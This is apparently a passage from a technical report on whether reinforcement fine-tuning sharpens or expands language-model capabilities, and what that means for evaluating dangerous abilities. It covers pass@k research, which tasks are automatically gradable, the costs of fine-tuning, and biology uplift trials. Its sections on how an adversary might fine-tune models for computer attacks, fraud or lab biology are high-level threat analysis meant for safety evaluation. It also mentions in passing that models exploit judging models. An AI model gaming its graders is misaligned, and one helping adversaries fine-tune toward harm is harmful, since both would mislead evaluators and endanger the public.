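| 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

Pass@k also shows differences between tasks that an average score hides. Suppose two models both score 5% on 100 of the accounting firm's tax questions. One solves every question 5% of the time, while the other always solves the same five and never the rest. With 64 attempts at each question, the first model solves about 96% of them at least once, while the second still solves only 5%. RFT has successes to reinforce on every question with the first model, but nothing to improve with the second.

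Researchers rarely draw exactly k attempts, because the result would be noisy. They draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and use this formula for each task:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 3 of 64 attempts are right, pass@8 is 33%. When k equals n, a task counts as solved if any attempt is right, so scores at the largest k can depend on a single correct answer per task.

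After 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%.

### Sharpening and expansion

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give exact definitions for the two things that training might do. They extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), where T is the largest number of rounds of interaction, such as searches, that a model may use in one attempt. The capability boundary of a model π is then

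$$\mathcal{B}_T(\pi) = \{q : \lim_{k \to \infty} \text{PASS@}(k,T)(q,\pi) > 0\}$$

A model's boundary is the set of tasks it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts of up to T rounds each. Training expands the boundary if the trained model's set contains at least one task that is not in the base model's set. Training sharpens the model on a task if the task is in both sets and the trained model is more likely to solve it in a single attempt. Zhai and colleagues call this sharpening "efficiency improvement".

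Reinforcement fine-tuning can expand the boundary of what a model can do while shrinking it elsewhere, because one new task counts as expansion even if the model loses several others.

Researchers can't apply the definition of expansion literally, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, and would eventually write any answer given unlimited attempts. They therefore measure the boundary with a fixed number of attempts, k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts training as expansion at a given k if it raises the probability of a correct choice above 1/k. A model with a success rate of exactly 1/k on a task has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k).

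Whether a gain counts as sharpening or expansion depends on k, the number of attempts the base model is given. Suppose RFT raises a model's success rate on a task from 0.1% to 5%. A researcher who gave the base model 64 attempts would probably see no successes and call the gain expansion. Another who gave it 10,000 attempts would see about ten successes and call the gain sharpening. If the task is harmful, the trained model is equally dangerous in both cases.

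### Evidence that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening. They took models that other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards and compared each one with its own starting model. For mathematics, these were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all trained with GRPO. Yue and colleagues sampled 128 or 1,024 answers to each problem, depending on the benchmark.

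The trained models did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern also held for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The starting models in those tests had already had some post-training, so the pattern isn't limited to models fresh from pretraining.

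Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. That one problem technically meets the definition of an expansion, but a difference of one could easily be chance.

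They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. The table gives its scores on 821 unseen problems of the same kind and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Unseen competition problems, pass@1 | Unseen competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
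| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The single-attempt score on the competition problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

The loss could have been a side effect of the sampling or training settings. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues sampled the trained models at a higher temperature, which adds randomness, but the starting models still did better at large k. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but that run stopped after 220 steps and its model also eventually fell behind the starting model. To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new, they measured how likely the starting model was to produce it. The trained model's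 answers were among those the starting model was most likely to write, but this test covered only two problems with 16 answers each.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its starting model at every k.

Verma repeated the comparison on the newer Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 mathematics problems, that fall is a drop from 20 solved problems to 19, which is well within the range of chance and fits unchanged coverage as well as it fits a loss. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, which is stronger evidence that training did not extend coverage. Verma treats the result as decisive only for this training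 set-up, and cancelled a longer training run because of it.

Verma also compared the probability of each token before and after training, using the first 64 tokens of Qwen3-14B's answers to 32 mathematics questions. The base model wrote these answers, always choosing its most likely next token. The half of the tokens about which it was least certain accounted for 99.8% of the change, and the most uncertain 5% for about half of it. This is what we would expect from sharpening, in which training settles choices that the base model was uncertain about. But because the base model wrote all the text, the measurement could not detect a line of reasoning that it would never have started.

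### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. A real model's guesses are not uniform, so its success rate from guessing could be higher or lower.

To check whether correct answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes answer them without reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the starting model had a sound solution to five of the six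 they could clearly judge, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing inflated both models' scores somewhat, but on these small numbers it doesn't explain why the starting model did better. It also can't explain the programming results, because a program that passes every test is almost never a guess.

The problem is worse with multiple-choice tests. Yao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. Before training, the model scored 28.1% with one attempt and 100% with 256 attempts. Random guessing would almost certainly find the right option within 256 attempts, so the perfect score isn't evidence of what the model knows. After GRPO, the model scored 40.1% with one attempt and 90.6% with 256. On some questions the trained model evidently gave the same wrong answers every time, while the untrained model had varied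 its guesses. The lower score with 256 attempts looks like a narrower capability boundary, but the model probably hasn't lost any knowledge.

Testing for a dangerous ability with pass@k therefore requires tasks that a model can't pass by luck, such as writing a working program. At large k, a model would appear to solve a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge regardless of what it knew.

### Training for longer

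*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes the main case for prolonged training. According to Yao and colleagues, Liu's team objects that studies such as Yue's stopped training after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. They report that longer training reaches solutions the base model had not found. To keep training stable, they periodically reset the reference copy of the model used in the KL penalty.

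Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps, and coverage fell as training went on. The run used a single kind of problem and no resets, so it doesn't test the ProRL recipe. Verma also points out that the Qwen3-14B experiment doesn't test this recipe, including its broad mixture of tasks. The strength of the claim depends on how many attempts the base model had, because a solution that never appears in a few hundred attempts may still appear once in a thousand.

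Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why short and long training could have opposite effects. They calculate the average change in the raw score (the logit) that a model gives to one possible next token v, from which its probability follows. Their result simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v) = \eta\,\pi(v)\,\big(\hat{A}(v) - \bar{A}\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, π(v) is the token's current probability and Â(v) is its advantage. Ā is the average advantage of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, the update has little effect on a token that the model almost never chooses, even if that token leads to better answers.

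Early in training, the model mostly samples choices it already favours. Training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, while a rare but better choice stays rare, so the range of choices the model samples can shrink. Later, the favoured choice's probability nears one and stops growing. If the model then samples the better choice, that choice scores above the average for its group of samples and the favoured choice scores below it, so probability moves from the favoured choice to the better one. Yao and colleagues confirmed the two stages in a toy model with three possible choices.

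The toy model gives the rare choice a higher reward than the common one. With a grader that returns only 1 or 0, a rare method has an advantage only if it leads to correct answers more often than the common method. If the common method always works, the rewards don't push the model away from it. And if the model never samples the better choice during training, nothing directly raises its probability. The theory describes how prolonged training could make rare successes more common, and whether that counts as expansion depends on k.

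Yao and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that learns only from below-average attempts. It lowers the probability of the failures and spreads it over all other answers, which keeps the answers varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems.

| Test | Attempts | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO on below-average attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 1 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
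| AMC 2023 | 256 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 13.6 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |

Ordinary GRPO left coverage unchanged on two of the tests and added two problems out of 30 on AIME 2024. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, it did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve. The modified version solved 20 of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 14 before training.

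Two things weaken this as evidence of new ability. First, more varied answers also mean more varied guesses, and guesses can succeed on AIME when a model gets many attempts. Second, the base model's score on AIME 2025 was still rising with more attempts, from 28.1% at 32 to 32.5% at 64, 38.3% at 128 and 46.7% at 256, so it would probably have solved some of the six extra problems after a few more doublings.

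### Help with the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues report larger gains in coverage from their curriculum, which combines ordinary training with a few worked solutions from a stronger model. Across the five models they tested, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

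The comparison with ordinary outcome-based training is less clear. Ordinary training left pass@256 almost unchanged on average, but the results for individual models and benchmarks varied widely. For Qwen3-8B, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than with the curriculum. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500 with a single attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model and benchmark. Ordinary training raised the score to 24.0% here, but to 74.4% in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Differences in the prompts, the training or the way the program reads answers could explain this, and part of the curriculum's gain may come from fixing problems that other set-ups don't have. For three of the five models, the counts of unsolved problems don't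 match the published pass@256 scores, so the figure of 226 is approximate.

Even so, a rise of 9.8 points in average pass@256 is the broadest evidence of expansion among these studies. The base models might have solved some of the new problems with more attempts, since a problem they failed 256 times could still have a success rate of 1.2%. But others may have become solvable because the models learned a method from the stronger model's solutions, which would agree with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model widens coverage. An outsider can also combine outcome-based training with a stronger model's solutions, so a limit on outcome-based training alone doesn't necessarily apply to them.

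### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues studied models that answer in a single response, and they suggested that interaction with an environment might let training extend a model's abilities further. Zhai and colleagues tested this with three sets of 100 questions. The first contained mathematics problems and allowed no tools. The second asked for comparisons, which need two separate searches. The third contained "bridge" questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must identify the director before searching for the nationality.

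They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 comparison and bridge questions for 1,000 steps, which took 55 hours on one graphics processor. They also trained a copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations for the same 200 questions. Each model then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching.

| Questions | Solved by the base model | Solved after SFT | Solved after GRPO | Gained and lost through GRPO |
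|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the bridge questions, the result was the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. The GRPO model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks whose steps depend on each other.

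The evidence for that conclusion is thin. If training had no effect and a question was as likely to become solvable as unsolvable, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Scores can also drift without relevant training. SFT on search questions, which contained no mathematics, raised the mathematics score from 84 to 89. A copy of the GRPO model saved 150 steps before the end of training solved only 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. The difference between GRPO and SFT is harder to attribute to chance, since the GRPO model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model did not and missed only one that the SFT model solved. But the difference is partly due to SFT making the model worse on these questions.

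More sampling from the base model might well have found the five new solutions. In each case, the base model usually found the first fact but then failed to use it properly in the second search. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift of probability toward strategies that the base model already used occasionally. Such a shift makes rare successes more common, which would count as sharpening at a larger k. Failure in all 64 attempts is also consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

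Search mattered far more than training did. Without search, the base model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions in 64 attempts at each. It solved 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with up to five. Repeated attempts can't make up for a missing tool if the model doesn't know the fact it needs, so an evaluator who gives a model thousands of attempts without tools could still miss most of what it can do with tools. An estimate of the limits of a model's capabilities therefore holds only for the tools and number of steps the evaluator allowed.

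Long tasks also blur the difference between sharpening and expansion. Suppose a task has 40 independent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 7,500 attempts, so almost any test would put the task outside the model's boundary. If RFT on the individual steps raised the success rate on each to 99%, the model would complete the task 67% of the time. The training would only have sharpened steps the model could already do, but an evaluator who had tried the whole task a few hundred times before training would see a new ability. Real steps aren't independent, and a model that can notice and repair its mistakes would start with a higher success rate. The gain from training would then be smaller, but whether the model could finish would still depend on its reliability on the steps.

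### Crossing a threshold by sharpening alone

RFT can push a model past a threshold on single-attempt scores without expanding the range of problems it can solve. Suppose MATH500 tested a dangerous skill, and the developer considered a model safe if it scored below 50%. Yue and colleagues' model would have counted as safe before training, when it scored 34.5%. After 150 steps it scored 74.4%, although its pass@256 had changed by only one point. On the harder competition problems, it would also have crossed a 20% threshold, since its score rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

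Researchers on both sides of the dispute found that training raised single-attempt scores on most of these tests. The dispute matters for estimating how far those scores could rise. If RFT only sharpens, a model's final single-attempt score can't exceed the share of tasks that the base model would solve given enough attempts. Training in these experiments stopped far short of that limit. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 on unseen competition problems was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. A developer who used the base model's pass@256 to forecast the score after RFT would have overestimated it in these runs. Better training could close some of the gap, and expansion could push the score beyond the limit.

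How much sharpening adds to the danger depends on whether an attacker can recognise success and tolerate failed attempts. An attacker who can check each attempt with a program doesn't need a reliable model, because a 5% success rate already gives a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. But if a failed attempt would alert a computer network's defenders or use up scarce materials, or if the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is of little use. Raising its success rate to 75% would make a large difference in those cases, even though the model could solve no new tasks.

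## Which dangerous tasks can be graded automatically

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) needs a score for every attempt, and even a small job makes thousands of attempts. It therefore improves a model most on tasks where a computer can tell success from failure cheaply, quickly and reliably. If nobody can score a dangerous task that way, an outsider can only train the model on a similar task and hope that the skill carries over.

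### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one takes seconds. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei calls this gap asymmetry of verification and shows how widely it varies. Engineers may need years to write the code for a large website, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take longer to check than to make. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

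Wei concludes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this verifier's law. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes nearly the same argument in *Verifiability* (2025). He thinks a model can practise a task if it can attempt it many times, starting afresh and receiving an automatic reward each time. Abilities that can't be practised this way have to come from imitation or carry over from other training, so he expects them to lag.

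The evidence for verifier's law is weaker than the name suggests. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have since solved them, but he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. A task can also be easy to check but almost impossible to learn, because RFT also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. For example, a login page shows at once whether a password is right, but every wrong guess gets the same result, so a model learns nothing from its failures.

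According to *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hard-to-verify tasks are too varied to treat as one category. A reader replied that AI will probably master tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others. The same distinction applies to dangerous tasks, because a well-funded adversary can pay for an expensive check only if one exists.

In *rethinking verifiability*, Yegon Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a program with tests, from problems where a person only has a set of related problems with known answers, such as past mathematics competitions. RFT can work with either. In the second case, a model can practise on the related problems and then work on one whose answer nobody knows. A developer who shows that nobody can grade the final harmful task therefore hasn't ruled out RFT, because an outsider might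 be able to grade the skills that task depends on.

### What a gradable task needs

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. OpenAI also advises making tasks hard to guess. Customers who want a model to handle new cases also need many varied examples. Only some of the accounting firm's tasks have these properties.

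| Property | "How much tax is due on these accounts?" | "How should this client structure the business?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear outcome | Accountants agree on the amount | Good accountants disagree |
| Fast check | A fraction of a second | Years, until the results are in |
| Many varied instances | Hundreds of past returns | A few clients, each with unusual circumstances |
| Low noise | The same answer always gets the same score | The result also depends on the market and changes in the law |
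| Resistance to guessing | An exact amount is hard to guess | With three possible structures, a guess is right a third of the time |

Preparation can make a task easier to grade. Wei's example is an answer key, which makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark. Test cases do the same for programs. The firm's accountants did this preparation when they agreed on 500 correct amounts. For a dangerous task, someone would also have to produce the answers, which could cost more than the training if the knowledge is secret or the only way to find an answer is to run an experiment.

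Variety matters less to someone with a single goal. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions to one problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. The system doesn't need to work on other problems. An adversary might not need a model that generalises either, but would still need a way to score attempts at their chosen task.

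Whether a task looks gradable also depends on the model. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, so a grading program would have had nothing to score, and people would probably have judged the task impossible to grade. A developer who decided two model generations ago that a task could not be graded should reassess it with current models.

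### Software security

Many tasks in software security have all the properties in the table. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program can check whether the model found the hidden string, return the target computer to its original state and start again. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Teachers and competition organisers have published many of these exercises.

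Attack is easier to score than defence because one working demonstration proves that a program has a flaw, while passing a set of tests doesn't prove that it has none. Defenders can also use these demonstrations to find and fix flaws, so the same training has legitimate uses.

Even for computer attacks, the score is a proxy for the ability that matters. The solver of an exercise knows that a solution exists, and usually nobody is trying to detect or stop the attempt. A real intruder has to find a weak target, avoid being noticed and deal with systems that nobody designed as a puzzle, and may get only one chance. Still, the exercise and the real attack both consist of commands on a computer, often running the same software, so the proxy is much closer to the real task than in fields where someone has to act on the model's advice by hand. Anyone arguing that a model can't carry out computer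 attacks therefore needs to allow for RFT more than someone making the same argument about laboratory work, although long attacks are harder to train for than short ones.

### Persuasion and fraud

A program can't determine from the text of a message whether it will persuade someone, because that depends on the reader. The only direct check is to see what people do. Karpathy lists video watch time among the things AI can learn to increase through practice, since a platform can record it automatically for huge numbers of viewers. An organisation that already has a large audience can therefore use that audience's behaviour as a reward.

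Without an automatic grader, feedback is slow and noisy. Suppose a charity wants to train a model to write appeal letters, and 2% of readers donate. If each letter goes to one reader, only 15% of groups of eight letters bring in any donation, and who receives the letter probably matters more than the wording. To show that a better letter had raised the rate from 2% to 2.5%, the charity would need about 14,000 readers for each version by the usual statistical standards. Training can average out some noise over many letters, but every attempt still requires a reader and may take days to score. Someone training a model to write fraudulent messages would face the same problems, and some of the people who saw through the messages would report them.

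A cheaper option is to let another model score the messages or play the part of the reader. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chat requests, scoring its answers with a reward model trained on human preferences. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, rose from 4.3% to 61.2%, while training on mathematics with a rule-based checker raised it only to 29.9%. But another language model decided who won, and scoring well with a judging model is different from getting a person to hand over money. Models readily exploit judges, so an outsider who trained a model this way would have to test its messages on real people to know whether it had become more persuasive or had only learned to score well.

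### Laboratory biology and chemistry

Laboratory work is the hardest of these fields to grade because the result that matters is physical. Someone has to carry out the experiment, which requires tacit skill (know-how learned by practice and hard to put into words), and then wait for the result. The job OpenAI logged had 20 steps of about 500 attempts each. If every attempt needed a three-day experiment, waiting for results would take about 82 years with the experiments run one after another, or 60 days in a laboratory that could run 500 at once.

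Most graders for biology and chemistry can therefore score only proxy tasks, such as answering questions or working out why an experiment failed from a written description. Models already do well on some of these. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities.

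Practice on science questions doesn't always improve scores even on the proxy. Yin and colleagues trained their model on 5,000 questions with known answers, mostly from science, engineering and mathematics. A small second model checked whether each answer matched the correct one. The score on MATH500 rose from 71.6 to 77.6 and the programming score from 58.5 to 84.2. But on GPQA, a set of 198 advanced science questions, the model got 77 right, down from 86 before training. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind, got 99 right. The GPQA differences are small enough that chance may have played a part. Still, they fit the idea that reasoning habits carry over between subjects more easily than knowledge does, and a grader can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

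In mathematics and computing, a program can check the result itself. AlphaEvolve could make discoveries by raising a score because a better score meant a better solution. In biology, a correct answer to a question is only part of what a person needs to make an experiment work.

### Whether better answers lead to better laboratory work

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much language models help novices in biology, one through tasks on a computer and the other through laboratory work. Both used models from around mid-2025.

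In the on-screen study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so novices were failing to use some of the models' ability even before any laboratory work began.

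The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

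The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across all the tasks, more people reached the step with models than without. An analysis that Hong and colleagues designed after seeing the results estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible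 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The top of that range is just below the bottom of the on-screen study's range. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different tasks and participants, and answering a question correctly is not the same as completing an experiment. But it suggests that a fourfold gain on biology questions can come with a much smaller gain in the laboratory.

The trial was also too small to settle the matter. So few people finished the core tasks that, if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial also used the developers' own models, which nobody had fine-tuned for these tasks, so it did not measure how much a specially trained model could help novices.

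Whether fine-tuning would close the gap depends on why the models helped so little. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues think people may learn techniques such as keeping samples free of contamination better by watching than by reading. If so, training a model to give better written answers would help little. Other problems came from the users. For example, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, and novices may not have known enough to notice bad advice.

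But some of the advice was wrong, and training might fix that. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, reports frequent incorrect advice and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Its comparison with 2026 models shows that advice has since become more accurate. The more bad advice contributed to the shortfall, the less a developer can rely on the trial to argue that better answers wouldn't help.

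In a post published by METR, one of the trial's researchers warns that such trials may underestimate real-world capability, because participants are slow to learn how to use the models and other people may later build better tools around them. The researcher reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. To test whether RFT on a proxy helps people in the laboratory, an evaluator would need to run a similar trial with a fine-tuned model.

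Even a large gain in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because an attacker faces other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from language models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only a judgement, but it is one of the few published attempts to connect a proxy score to actual harm.

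### What could weaken the limit

A developer might argue that RFT adds little in biology, persuasion and similar fields because outsiders can't grade the real task, but that argument could weaken in several ways.

**Judging models** can score tasks that have no exact check. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems, once with a rule-based checker and once with a reward model that had no access to the correct answers. The checker raised the MATH500 score by 8.2 points and the reward model by 7.2. The reward model did worse on harder problems. It added 0.1 points on Olympiad problems, compared with 2.6 for the checker, and it also added less than the checker on AIME. Judging models also have extensive knowledge of mathematics. In a field where the important knowledge is unpublished, a judging model is more likely to reward answers that only sound right.

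**Simulators** can replace slow experiments with calculation. An engineer who wants a quieter fan can score thousands of designs with an airflow program and build only the best few. But training raises the simulated score, so it will also find designs that score well only because the program's predictions are wrong. Simulation is currently more useful in engineering than in most laboratory biology because computers predict airflow much better than they predict how living cells behave. A better simulator would make more of the real task gradable.

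**Automated laboratories** could remove the need for manual skill and run many experiments in parallel. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not apply once people connect language models to tools that automate laboratory work. But robots don't make cells grow faster, so 20 rounds of three-day experiments would still take two months. An outsider would also need to own such a laboratory or hide the purpose of the work from the company running it, which a state could probably do but few amateurs could.

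Projects that nobody can grade as a whole may still contain steps that a computer can check. Kim makes this point and adds that an agent can create its own checks while it works. In laboratory research, some planning and analysis happens on a computer and is easier to check than bench work. RFT might greatly improve those steps but leave the rest unchanged, and the weakest step would still limit the project.

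Legitimate training can improve a model's dangerous capabilities without anyone grading a dangerous task. Gains can transfer from one subject to another, as they did from mathematics to programming in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and skills in harmless and harmful biology overlap much more than skills in those two subjects do. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system whose specialised training reduced errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols, which are improvements researchers want for ordinary work. A developer would miss such gains if it tested only whether outsiders can grade the harmful task, or if it assumed that the advice of mid-2025 models is still typical.

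## Data, compute and expertise needed

Besides a way to grade the task, reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) requires tasks for the model to practise on, computers to run the training, and enough skill to notice when it goes wrong. A developer who argues that these are out of reach has to say for whom, because a hobbyist, a well-funded group and a state face very different limits.

### Data

OpenAI advised customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and accepted up to 50,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Microsoft suggests that newcomers begin with 10 to 100.

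These numbers are low because each example in RFT is a question the model can attempt repeatedly. If the accounting firm's model goes through the 500 tax questions five times, making eight attempts at each question per pass, training produces 20,000 scored rollouts.

A question stops being useful once the model can answer it reliably, because all its attempts then earn the same reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model reached a higher score when they permanently dropped every problem it solved at least 90% of the time. If the firm's 500 questions were all variations on one deduction, the model might soon master them and learn little else. Fifty questions about different parts of the tax code could teach it more.

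The mix of training tasks also affects which skills improve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They counted how many CodeContests programming problems each copy could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. One copy solved more than the starting model, and the other solved fewer.

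Someone who can't collect many examples of a task may still be able to improve a model at it by training on a different task. The copy trained only on mathematics raised its score on a puzzle called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. But when Cheng and colleagues gave a Gemma model the same training, its single-attempt score on BoxNet fell. This effect depends on the starting model, so outsiders and evaluators can't count on it without testing.

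Someone who understands a task well enough to write a program that generates examples and checks answers can produce more examples with almost no extra effort. Sagtani and Garg generated 1,877 faulty computing jobs from 30 templates. Most of the design work went into the templates and the grader. They also adjusted the difficulty until a mid-range model scored between 0.60 and 0.75, so that the tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible. Microsoft calls the grader the main driver of success and tells customers to put a disproportionate share of their effort into it.

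Whoever writes the examples and the grader for a dangerous task needs to know the field. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to see how much harm an adversary could do with it. They note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice could download public question sets, but might not be able to tell which questions matter or whether a grader is rewarding the right thing.

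### What a training job costs

OpenAI charged $100 per hour of RFT on o4-mini when it opened the service to verified organisations in May 2025. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, still listed that price in late August 2026, two months before o4-mini shut down. Customers who shared their training data could get a 50% discount, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*.

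According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay for the time the service spends generating rollouts, grading them, updating the model and running validation, but not for queueing, setup or safety checks. In the guide's example, a six-hour job has four billable hours and costs $400. Customers whose grader is an OpenAI model also pay for the tokens it uses.

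The job that OpenAI logged, with 20 steps of about 12 minutes each, would also have cost about $400, or about 4 cents for each of its roughly 10,000 rollouts.

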